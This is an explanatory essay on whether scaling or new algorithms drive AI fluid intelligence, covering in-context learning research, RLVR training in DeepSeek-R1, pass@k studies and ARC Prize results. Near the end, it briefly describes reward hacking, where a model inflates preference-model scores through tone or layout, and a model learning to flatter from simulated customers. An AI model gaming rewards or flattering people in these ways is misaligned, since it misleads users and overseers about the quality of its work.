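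Training models to reason was an algorithmic innovation that built on an ability that had already emerged. According to Pachocki, GPT-4 could already make productive use of written reasoning, which prompted OpenAI to train for it. He describes such training as drawing out abilities that pretraining has created. Whether reasoning counts as emergent therefore depends on the baseline. Relative to the methods of early 2023, it required a new training stage. In December 2026 that stage is standard, so doing more of it counts as scaling. The useful baseline for a forecast is today's method, which combines pretraining, RLVR, long reasoning and an ordinary harness.

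A harness that preserves memory is easier to classify. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed the harness to preserve memory. The weights didn't change, so the improvement can't have emerged from training. It came from a small change in how the system is built, closer to tuning than to a new paradigm. The model's ability to use the extra memory well may still have emerged from training, and putting an older model in the same harness would test this. If the older model still fails, the harness was necessary but not sufficient.

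Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes agent harnesses that do more, such as Codex and Claude Code, which break large projects into tasks a model can handle. If programmers wrote the rules for breaking up a project, part of the skill is theirs, but if the model decides how to do it, the skill belongs to the model and could improve with scale.

Synthetic data, meaning training material that AI systems produce, blurs the line between data and algorithms. Ho and colleagues left out models that learn from a larger model's outputs, partly because the figure for the final training run doesn't include the computing power used to make such data. The first use of a general procedure for producing synthetic text is best counted as an innovation, while using the same procedure to produce ten times as much varied text is best counted as scaling. Producing a million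 puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI is different, because the developers have chosen a specific skill for the model to practise. A high score on such puzzles would be a result of design and would mostly reflect crystallized intelligence. An ability counts as emergent only if it reaches well beyond what the data was meant to teach.

### Why the two routes work together

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject. In chess, for instance, programs based on massive search defeated programs built around what experts understood about the game. Sutton's argument is against building human expertise into a system, though people often cite it against new algorithms in general. Search and learning are themselves algorithms that somebody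 had to invent, and a better general way of learning, such as one that retains what it learns while in use, would be consistent with his argument.

The scaling hypothesis, which the writer Gwern Branwen set out in 2020 after the release of GPT-3, goes further. It holds that once someone has found a simple architecture that keeps improving with size, increasingly sophisticated behaviour will emerge as people train larger versions on more data. On this view, emergence depends on an earlier algorithmic innovation, but it is unclear whether the decisive innovation has already happened. The switch from LSTMs to transformers shows that the choice of architecture to scale mattered, and neither Sutton nor Branwen offers a way to predict where a given architecture will stop improving.

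Computing power also helps researchers find better algorithms, because they need experiments to learn which ideas work. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, doubling the compute for experiments speeds up progress by about 37% with the same researchers. So part of what is counted as algorithmic progress depends on hardware, though not on the size of any single training run.

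Better algorithms may be useless without the hardware to exploit them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 5, raising A from 10 to 100 leaves capability at 25. With T at 100, the same improvement raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000.

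If real algorithms behave even partly like this, a shortage of chips or energy would slow both routes at once, as Gundlach and colleagues warn. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms for large scale because they expected to have more compute each year. If they expected no growth, they might look for methods that work well with little compute, and progress would then slow less than past figures imply.

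## Learning to learn from text prediction at scale

During pretraining, a language model only has to predict the next token, but that token often depends on facts found only earlier in the same document. If a short story introduces a lighthouse keeper called Odile Marchetti on its first page, the model can hardly predict her surname ten pages later without using that page. Manuals define their own abbreviations, and the first rows of a table often show the pattern of the rest. A model that learns such details from the document has a lower loss than one that relies on stored knowledge alone. Pretraining therefore rewards in-context learning, although no developer had to set it as a goal.

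The argument that scale will be enough extends this idea to fluid intelligence in general. It has three premises: varied text rewards general ways of learning, larger models can represent them, and training finds them. Most of the evidence comes from small models, where researchers can control all the input.

### Induction heads

The best-understood part of in-context learning is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) studied this mechanism in 34 transformers. A transformer contains attention heads, which let each token draw information from earlier ones. An induction head is an attention head that relies on another in an earlier layer. Suppose a text contains "Odile Marchetti" and later "Odile" again, and each name is one token. The earlier head marks each token with the one before it, so "Marchetti" is marked as following "Odile". At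 the second "Odile", the induction head finds the token with that mark and makes "Marchetti" more likely to be predicted next. This also works for two random tokens that never appeared together in the training data.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Most of this advantage appeared in a short period early in training, just as induction heads formed. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed no such jump. In small models, disabling the heads removed much of the ability, but for large models the evidence was only correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a direct test on bigger models. With their induction heads disabled, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights predicted patterned sequences no better than chance,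 and a 3-billion-weight model did much worse than before. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

Copying falls far short of fluid intelligence. An induction head alone couldn't answer the earlier "dax 10" question, because the answer, 21, appears nowhere in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues found that some of these heads also match items that are similar but not identical. It is unclear how much of a large model's in-context learning induction heads explain, but they do show that text prediction can produce a procedure that works on content the model has never seen.

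Long patterns may be harder to learn. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the training time before an induction head emerges in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length quadruples the training time.

### The properties of text that favour it

Not all data produces in-context learning. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) trained models on sequences of eight handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth character to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could memorize the labels. The researchers then tested the models on new characters with arbitrary labels, which a model could learn only from the sequence.

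Models learned from the sequence only if the training data was "bursty", meaning that the same character tended to appear several times in one sequence, and included many different characters that were each rare. It also helped if a character's label could vary between sequences but stayed the same within each one. Ordinary text has all these properties. An unusual surname might appear fifty times in one novel and nowhere else, and "bank" usually keeps one meaning within a document.

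In most of these experiments, a model that got better at learning from the sequence got worse at remembering fixed labels. The two abilities coexisted when a few characters were very common and most were rare, in roughly the same proportions as words in natural languages. Architecture also mattered, because recurrent networks of the same size, which read a sequence one item at a time, never learned new characters from the sequence when trained on the same data.

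### From memorizing tasks to learning new ones

*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) examines how many tasks a model must practise before it can learn new ones. The researchers made thousands of tasks from one set of handwritten digits by scrambling the images and shuffling the labels differently for each task. With few tasks, the model memorised them all and gained nothing from examples in the prompt. With more tasks, it used the examples to recognise which familiar task it was facing. It learned tasks it had never seen only when it was large enough and had practised at least 8,192 tasks.

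The procedure also worked, to varying degrees, on other kinds of images. After 99 labelled examples, a model trained only on scrambled digits classified pictures of clothing correctly 62% of the time, compared with 51% for a network that updated its weights after each example. On small colour photographs, the model's accuracy was 19%, compared with 10% for guessing.

A made-up example shows how recognising a task differs from learning one. Suppose a model has trained only on lines through the origin with slopes of 1 and 4. It sees the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) and has to predict y at x = 3. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, give the best strategy for a model that assumes every task comes from its training set. It averages the stored slopes, giving each one the weight

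exp(−total squared error ÷ 2σ²)

where σ² measures the random noise in the data. Slope 1 predicts 1 and 2 for the two points, a total squared error of 1 + 4 = 5. Slope 4 predicts 4 and 8, an error of 4 + 16 = 20. With σ² = 0.25, slope 4 gets about a ten-trillionth of the weight of slope 1, so the memorizer answers 3. It has chosen the nearest line it knows, although neither point lies on it.

A general learner works out the slope from the points:

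slope = sum of x·y ÷ (sum of x² + σ²) = 10 ÷ (5 + σ²)

Without noise, the slope is 2 and the answer is 6. With σ² = 0.25, the formula gives a smaller answer, about 5.7, because noise may have exaggerated the slope.

Training on these two slopes would produce the memorizer, because it is more accurate on familiar lines. It usually needs only one noisy point to tell slope 1 from slope 4, while the general learner needs several to estimate a slope well. Adding slopes to the training set removes this advantage. If the set contained hundreds of slopes between 0 and 5, a memorizer would also answer about 6, because one of its stored lines would be close to the correct line.

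Raventós and colleagues used tasks with eight slopes, one for each of eight inputs, which are harder to cover with memorized tasks. If 16,384 training tasks are spread evenly, they provide only about 3.4 values per slope, too few for a memorizer to do well on new tasks. Yet somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the researchers' transformer changed its behaviour. Below this threshold, more training on the same tasks pushed it towards memorizing. Above it, more training brought it closer to the general formula, even though memorizing would still have given a lower training loss. Each time the researchers doubled the number of slopes, the threshold only about doubled, while the space of possible tasks grew exponentially.

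### Whether the procedure reaches beyond its training tasks

The new tasks in that experiment came from the same range as the old ones. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) left part of the range out of training. Each task had ten slopes, which together can be pictured as a direction in ten-dimensional space. The researchers trained each model only on directions within a certain angle of a chosen one. When that angle was less than about 120 degrees, models did well only on directions like those in training. When it was larger, they did about equally well on every direction, including the one opposite the chosen direction.

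This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in ten dimensions about 94% of all directions lie within 120 degrees of any given one. With noisy data, the change came at about 135 degrees, which covers more than 99% of directions. But models trained only on directions within 45 degrees, less than 1% of the total, already did better outside that range than the best possible memorizer. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves for a simplified model that training on varied tasks can enable it to learn tasks that had zero probability in training, and finds the same effect in transformers like GPT-2.

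All these tasks still have the same form, a weighted sum of inputs. Large language models encounter far more varied tasks, and theorists have proposed that they mostly recognize them. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved that if pretraining text is a mixture of many hidden tasks, a model can efficiently pick up one of them from a prompt, but mainly by identifying it. In the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet goes further, arguing that language models retrieve small programs they memorized in training and fail when none fits. He gives the example of an early version of ChatGPT, which said that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers because a trick question comparing one kilo of each is all over the web.

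*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether large models can learn from material that was almost certainly not in their training data. Experts wrote 500 documents and 1,899 tasks based on them. The documents included the laws of a fictional country and the manual of an imaginary drone service. Without the documents, the one model tested solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With them, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The models did worst on tasks that required them to find a law in experimental data or work out how a simulated environment behaved, solving 11.8% of these on average.

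These scores understate what the models learned. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every one of about 17 requirements. A model that met each requirement 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. GPT-5.1 made formatting errors in 35% of its failed answers. Scores also depend on which model grades the answers. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored just 3.7% when it graded its own answers.

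CL-bench is also mostly a test of careful reading. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced about 17,500 requirements to their sources and found that the document or task states 72% of them outright, while only 2% have to be inferred from examples. The low scores therefore measure reliability more than the ability to infer new rules. The rules that GPT-6 Astra wrote down while playing ARC-AGI-3 games are better evidence of that ability, but its developers had trained it in many ways besides text prediction.

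### Whether varied text rewards general learning

The small experiments support this premise for simple tasks. Nobody knows whether ordinary text has passed a similar threshold for harder tasks, because nobody can count the tasks it contains. A page of a chemistry textbook might contain one task or fifty, depending on what counts as a separate task.

Predicting text also trains some kinds of learning more than others. A model can lower its loss by learning a character's name or the rules of a fictional game within one document. But few documents record everything a person read, tried and got wrong while learning a job for six months, so predicting text provides little practice in the long-run kind of fluid intelligence. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) suggests that a model could get around this by handling a long task it has never seen as a chain of familiar subtasks. That would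 not help when the job requires new skills.

A more practical objection is that developers may run out of text. Epoch AI, a research institute, has estimated that this will happen with general-purpose text between 2026 and 2032. A rough calculation makes these dates plausible. Chinchilla popularized growing model size and training text in equal proportion, which means the text has to grow with the square root of computing power. If computing power grows fivefold a year, the text has to grow 2.2-fold a year. A developer starting from the 15.1 trillion tokens in the first training stage of the largest K2-Horizon model would then need about 170 trillion after three years.

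Developers can sometimes create useful variety without new material. Kirsch and colleagues produced general learning by scrambling a single set of digits in thousands of ways. But the scrambled tasks all had the same structure, and real problems differ in more ways than that. AI-written text could likewise add many new documents but few new kinds of problem.

Developers can also get more out of the text they have. Raventós and colleagues found that further practice on the same tasks improves general learning above the threshold and harms it below. But the extra practice used fresh examples, so the result doesn't show that repeating the same text would work as well. Better algorithms could raise sample efficiency during pretraining, but relying on them means accepting that scale alone isn't enough. The text limit is therefore a stronger objection to scaling today's pretraining than to AI progress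 in general.

### Whether larger models can represent it

Even small models can implement simple learning procedures. Two layers are enough for an induction head, and the transformer that Raventós and colleagues trained had eight. In the experiments of Kirsch and colleagues, general learning appeared only above a certain model size, but the finished learner was limited by its working memory, the amount of information it could carry from one example to the next. Adding weights doesn't by itself remove this limit, so even a model with an excellent learning procedure would have trouble accumulating months of experience.

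Chollet doubts that networks can represent the right procedures at all. A trained network is a fixed chain of smooth transformations, which he considers a poor fit for exact step-by-step methods such as carrying digits in addition. He reports that language models without a calculator added numbers correctly only about 70% of the time. This objection is strongest for a model that has to answer immediately. A model that writes out its steps can apply the same transformations repeatedly, and the chess results described earlier show how much this improves reliability.

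Extra capacity also has a drawback, because it makes memorizing easier. When Raventós and colleagues enlarged a small model, it needed more varied tasks before it began to generalize. The effect disappeared in their bigger model, and weight decay, a common method that discourages large weights, reduced the variety needed. Still, the result suggests that enlarging a model may also require more varied training data.

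### Whether training finds it and keeps it

Training often finds the general procedure before the specialised one. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, explain why with artificial documents. In one of their experiments, the vocabulary has 32 words, and each document comes from one of 512 topics, which differ only in how often each word occurs. A general learner can ignore the topics and estimate each word's probability from the document so far:

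probability = (times the word has appeared + 1) ÷ (words so far + 32)

The general rule adds one to the count of each of the 32 words in the vocabulary, so a word that has appeared 11 times in the first 64 words gets an estimated probability of 12 ÷ 96, or 12.5%. This rule belongs to a simple family with 32² = 1,024 adjustable numbers, while storing 31 word frequencies for each of 512 topics takes 15,872. A model needs more text to learn more numbers, so it learns the general rule first.

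The same theory implies that the general rule eventually fades. Once the training text is much longer than about 16,000 tokens, the model can learn the individual topics. It then predicts familiar topics better and new ones worse. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that this fading is inevitable as data grows, unless something limits the model's size or its training. In 2022, Chan and colleagues had already seen in-context learning weaken during training.

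*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) describes a real language model in which stored answers overrode in-context learning in some cases without destroying it. The prompt said that a person with a made-up name lived in a made-up city, then asked where the person lived. The original model repeated the city in the prompt. After further training, it sometimes named a different city, apparently from memory, but for other names it still followed the prompt.

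The main reply is that enough variety in the training data can prevent fading altogether. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from different random processes and found evidence of two thresholds in the number of processes. Below the lower threshold, the model memorized the processes without learning the best general method. Between the two, it learned that method but later replaced it with memorization. Within this range, halving the distance to the higher threshold made the general method last about four times as long. Above the higher threshold, the model apparently couldn't store all the processes, and it kept the general method for as long as training continued. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), test error similarly rises during training when there are few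 tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

Large language models probably resemble the high-variety case. New people, companies and programs keep appearing in text, far too many for any model to memorize completely. Fading would become a bigger risk if fresh text ran out while developers kept enlarging their models and training them for longer on the same topics.

### What larger pretraining runs had achieved by 2024

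Chollet's historical objection is harder to answer. He says models grew by four or five orders of magnitude without getting better at handling novelty. General-purpose models had reached only 5% on ARC-AGI-1 by 2024, which supports him because it shows how little larger pretraining runs had added.

Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the same test in July 2026, according to ARC Prize. That refutes the claim that systems built on pretrained transformers can't do such puzzles. But the model reasoned before it answered, so the score doesn't show that more pretraining would have been enough.

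Defenders of scale can reply that pretraining had already created an early skill at written reasoning, which a test of instant answers couldn't detect and which OpenAI later trained further. If so, the scores from 2020 to 2024 reflect how people used the models as well as what the models had learned. Defenders who argue this can still claim that pretraining supplies the foundations of fluid intelligence, but not that predicting more text is enough.

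## Reasoning gained through reinforcement learning

Pretraining leaves a model with some skill at written reasoning, and RLVR, which rewards answers that a computer can check, makes that skill far more useful. OpenAI did this first with o1 but kept most of the details private. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented case. DeepSeek began with a trial version, R1-Zero, made by applying RLVR to a pretrained model without first showing it any examples of good reasoning, so R1-Zero's reasoning can only have come from pretraining and the rewards.

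### The training loop

Each training step used 32 questions, mostly problems in mathematics, coding and logic:

1. The model writes 16 attempts at each question, reasoning first and then giving an answer.
2. A program scores each attempt. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in coding it runs the model's program on test cases. The model also earns a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places, but nothing scores the reasoning itself.
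3. The training software compares each attempt with the other 15 at the same question.
4. It makes every token in the better attempts a little more probable and every token in the worse ones a little less probable.
5. The updated model moves on to new questions.

The comparison in the third step uses this formula:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets +3.87 and the others −0.26, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from the question.

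DeepSeek also penalized the model slightly for drifting from a reference copy of itself. But it replaced the copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the model could change a lot over the full run of 10,400 steps and 5.3 million attempts. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, a competition for strong American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, far above the average human competitor's.

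### Longer answers and second thoughts

During training, R1-Zero's reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The model began to check its results, drop approaches that weren't working and try others. While solving one equation, it squared both sides twice, reached an awkward fourth-degree equation, wrote "Wait, wait" and started again. At one point in training, its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly.

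Nobody rewarded the model for checking its work, but training can still reinforce the habit if it leads to more correct answers. Suppose a fifth of attempts include a check, and these are right 45% of the time, while the rest are right 30% of the time. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.33. Attempts with a check average 0.12 above that, and the others 0.03 below. Each update makes above-average attempts more likely, so checking becomes a little more common.

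The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), says that models develop such strategies "spontaneously". The training didn't prescribe them, but the model already had these habits before it began. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics problems to the pretrained model from which DeepSeek made R1-Zero. This model already wrote "Aha" and "wait", and sometimes went back to look for errors. R1-Zero did this more often, though its answers weren't necessarily more accurate when it did.

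Longer reasoning isn't always better, either. Liu and colleagues attribute some of the growth in answer length to a flaw in the common form of DeepSeek's method, which divides an answer's reward or penalty by its length. Each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in one of 1,000 tokens, so the model's wrong answers tend to get longer. When the researchers removed the division, wrong answers stopped getting longer.

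They also found that some apparent gains may come from learning a format. One small pretrained model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved 69% of a set of mathematics problems when given only the questions, but none when also given DeepSeek's instructions about where to put the reasoning and the answer. If developers train such a model with those instructions, much of its improvement will come from recovering an ability it already had.

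### What many attempts reveal

To find out whether RLVR creates ability or makes existing ability reliable, researchers give the original model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@k is about 10% for ten attempts, 63% for 100 and 92% for 256. A model that nearly always fails at a problem can therefore still be able to solve it, in the sense that it sometimes does.

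RLVR can raise a model's average success rate on single attempts while lowering the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. Suppose a model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 1% of the time, and after RLVR it solves A 90% of the time and B never. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 10.5% to 45%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts has fallen from 96% to 50%.

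Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion weights, before and after RLVR on mathematics, coding and problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the originals generally caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-weight model on 2,000 competition problems and also tested it on 821 new ones.

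| Training steps | Practised problems, 1 attempt | Practised problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The original models could also solve most of the problems that the trained models could. Given enough attempts at the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, one trained model solved 19, and its original solved those 19 and four more.

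Lucky guesses could explain part of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the original model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved. In five of the six clear cases, at least one solution was properly reasoned. The results were similar in coding, where guessing is almost useless because a program has to pass a set of tests.

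### Whether more training would change the result

The training runs that Yue and colleagues studied most closely were small. The longest in the table involved about 460,000 attempts of at most 8,192 tokens each. Training R1-Zero, a far larger model, involved nearly twelve times as many attempts, with a limit that reached 65,536 tokens. Yue and colleagues leave open whether larger runs would overtake the original model. In their own experiment, longer training worsened the result over 256 attempts, but raising the number of attempts per question during training from 8 to 32 slightly improved the result over 128 attempts.

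Their explanation is that a model can only learn from solutions it happens to find. A Go program can start from random moves because the board has just 361 points, but random text almost never solves a mathematics problem. RLVR therefore has to start from attempts that pretraining made likely, and it tends to stay close to them.

Training on easier problems first might get around this. If a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, only about one in 6,000 groups of 16 attempts will contain a success. If training on easier problems of the same kind raises its success rate to 1 in 100, about 15% of groups will contain one, and RLVR can then raise the rate further. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such a curriculum can take a model beyond what the original could do.

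Yue and colleagues also found that a small model does better after training on a stronger model's solutions, however many attempts it gets. The small model could evidently learn to reason better than it did under RLVR. This suggests that RLVR's weakness is exploration, and a better way of exploring would be an algorithmic innovation.

### When reliability amounts to a new ability

The distinction between new and existing ability matters much less on long problems, because errors accumulate, as in the 50-step task described earlier. If a solution requires 200 correct steps, a pretrained model that gets each one right 80% of the time is capable of every step, but would need more attempts than anyone could run to get them all right in one attempt. If RLVR raises its accuracy per step to 99%, it solves the whole problem in about 13% of attempts.

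Tests with 256 or 1,024 attempts can't detect a change like this, because they only cover problems that the original model solves at least once in about a thousand attempts. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, yet it seems implausible that the pretrained model would produce o3's hardest solutions within a thousand attempts. This is a judgement about closed models, not a measurement, but the arithmetic makes it reasonable.

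Yue and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that RLVR, as small open projects used it in early 2025, added few new ideas, but weak evidence about how far a model can get by combining familiar steps reliably. The 2026 proofs suggest that it can get very far, though the models that produced them also had better pretraining. A model still won't solve a problem that requires a step it would never try, however reliable it is on the other steps.

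### Whether trained reasoning carries over to other fields

In one reply to Greenblatt's account of fluid intelligence, RLVR is a source of crystallized intelligence. On this view, pretraining supplies only weak fluid intelligence, in the form of in-context learning, and RLVR adds practised skill at reasoning about particular topics. The model can solve new problems within those topics, so it looks fluid, but far enough outside them it falls back to the level that pretraining gave it. People, by contrast, can often reason well about a topic before they have practised doing so.

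A rival view is that pretraining teaches a model the component skills of intelligence but not how to combine them well, since predicting text isn't the same as solving problems. On this view, RLVR then teaches the model to break a problem down, check its work and judge which of its skills to trust. These habits should help with almost any topic.

Yue and colleagues' experiment supports the first view. Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy on single attempts rose by 16 points on the practised problems but only 3 points on new problems from the same collection, so most of the later gain was specific to the practised problems. But by step 450 the model had gone through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times, whereas R1-Zero went through a much larger collection 1.6 times. This difference could matter, because in Raventós and colleagues' experiments with slopes, too little variety pushed the models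 towards memorizing.

In developing the finished DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek briefly trained the model on written examples, then tested it before and after a round of RLVR on reasoning problems.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 57.5 | 63.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 74.1 | 83.8 |
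| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 66.1 | 70.7 |
| IF-Eval | Following instructions | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Answers that users would prefer | 50.1 | 55.8 |
| Arena-Hard | Answers that users would prefer | 77.0 | 73.2 |

The model's score on exam questions rose by nearly ten points, but its score for following instructions hardly changed, and its scores on the two tests of users' preferences moved in opposite directions. The gains in mathematics and graduate-level science overstate the benefit, because they partly make up for losses in the previous training stage. Exam questions also resemble the training problems, since each has one correct answer. The trained reasoning seems to have carried over to other subjects much better than to other kinds of task.

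In the chess results described earlier, reasoning helped GPT-5 a great deal even on boards with randomly placed pieces. This suggests that performance on unfamiliar problems does not fall all the way back to the level of pretraining. The near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 also fit the view that habits of reasoning carry over to new tasks, unless developers had trained their models on many similar games.

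Each view is probably right about a different part of the skill. Breaking a problem down is useful almost anywhere, but checking helps only on topics where the model can recognise its mistakes. In chess, a model can identify an illegal move from the rules alone, but a model reviewing its advice on a family quarrel may miss what is wrong with it, however long it thinks.

It is still unclear how quickly trained reasoning weakens as problems become less like those in training. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues describe the conditions under which it generalizes as poorly understood. They test models on questions about cause and effect, which they can make unfamiliar in two separate ways, by changing the kind of question (for instance, from what usually happens to what would have happened otherwise) or by making the network of causes more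 complex. A model with general reasoning skill should cope with either change, while one that has only practised certain kinds of question might manage only more complex versions of them.

### Practice for almost any topic

If RLVR makes models strong mainly in the topics they practise, developers can add more topics. Each topic needs a training environment, which is a supply of tasks and a way to score the results. People have built many of these environments by hand, which is slow.

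Programs can already generate unlimited tasks in some areas. *Reasoning Gym* (2025) presents a collection of environments that generate reasoning problems at adjustable levels of difficulty and check every answer automatically. It is meant to let models keep improving after they have exhausted a fixed set of problems. Such generators are easy to write when a problem is easier to build than to solve. For example, a program can multiply two large prime numbers, give a model the product to factor, and check the answer against the original primes without factoring anything itself.

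If AI systems could build good training environments for almost any topic, training could cover more topics, and fewer problems would require reasoning about something entirely unfamiliar. A system that could build an environment for each new job and practice in it quickly, using little compute, would have a partial substitute for long-run fluid intelligence.

The cost of training would limit how narrowly a system could specialise. If it needed 5.3 million attempts, as many as R1-Zero made, and each used 5,000 tokens at a dollar per million tokens, the attempts alone would cost about $27,000. A company might pay this to train an AI accountant that it can copy thousands of times, but not to teach it the habits of a single client, which a human accountant picks up in a few meetings.

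It is also uncertain whether automatic environments would speed up progress or only sustain it. Redwood Research's *trust me bro just one more rl scale* argues that the steady trend in AI capabilities already consists of many advances that each seemed huge to the people working on them. If so, a new source of training tasks could be one of the advances needed to keep the trend going.

### Topics that resist automatic checking

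Some work has no answer that a program can check. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* contrasts the verifiable answers of mathematics and code with readers' subjective preferences. Developers can train a second model to predict those preferences and use its scores as rewards. But the model in training may then learn to raise its score, perhaps with a confident tone or a tidy layout, without writing any better, which is called reward hacking. Guo and colleagues saw signs of it when they trained for too long on predicted preferences, so they used such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage.

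Other work can be checked, but only slowly. DeepSeek did little RLVR on software engineering because each evaluation took so long, and R1 improved much less there than in mathematics. A business plan might take a year to succeed or fail, and luck or a competitor could decide the outcome. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* is mildly pessimistic about extending RLVR to fields with such sparse rewards, where research becomes more like the difficult work of training robots.

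Models also learn less from each attempt at a long task. Sixteen attempts of 65,536 tokens each come to about a million tokens, but scoring each attempt right or wrong yields at most 16 bits of information in total. The loop rewards every token in a successful attempt equally, including the mistakes that the model later corrected. It needs many attempts to separate the decisions that mattered from those that didn't, and a year-long task doesn't allow that many.

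Simulations could make slow tasks faster, but someone has to know enough about the task to make them realistic. An environment for training a model to sell needs simulated customers who object and change their minds as real ones do. If they all give in to flattery, the model will learn to flatter. An AI system could probably build a realistic simulation of a field it knows well, but it would find this hardest in the fields where it most needs practice.

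## New algorithms proposed for fluid intelligence

OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that AI models generalize far worse than people do. He compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but will probably have a worse career than a student who does well after only 100 hours. He doubts that evolution fully explains the human advantage, because people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and both are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people probably have a better way of learning and that researchers could find it.

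Researchers who agree with him disagree widely about what is missing. The ARC Prize competitions measure how well some of their ideas work, because the rules stop entrants from simply using the largest models. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) reports that an ARC-AGI-2 entry must run offline on four graphics chips with 24 gigabytes of memory each, and has twelve hours to solve 240 hidden puzzles, or three minutes per puzzle.

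| Year | Test | Winner | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | The ARChitects | 53.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC | 24.03% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Fields Model | 91.25% |

### Searching for a program

Chollet proposes a system that writes a new program for each problem and tests it on the examples, rather than retrieving memorized programs.

Program search is difficult because there are so many possible programs. With 50 basic operations, there are 50⁶, or about 16 billion, programs of six steps. If a neural network can pick out the five most promising operations at each step, only 5⁶, or 15,625, remain. Chollet therefore wants to use neural networks' intuition to guide an explicit search. In 2025, he and Knoop founded a company, Ndea, to pursue this approach.

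A language model can supply the intuition. In 2024, Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. This solved about half of the public puzzles, while GPT-4o alone solved very few. A program can fit all the examples and still be wrong, just as the rule that green shapes fall and magenta ones vanish fits the first example in the puzzle described earlier but is wrong.

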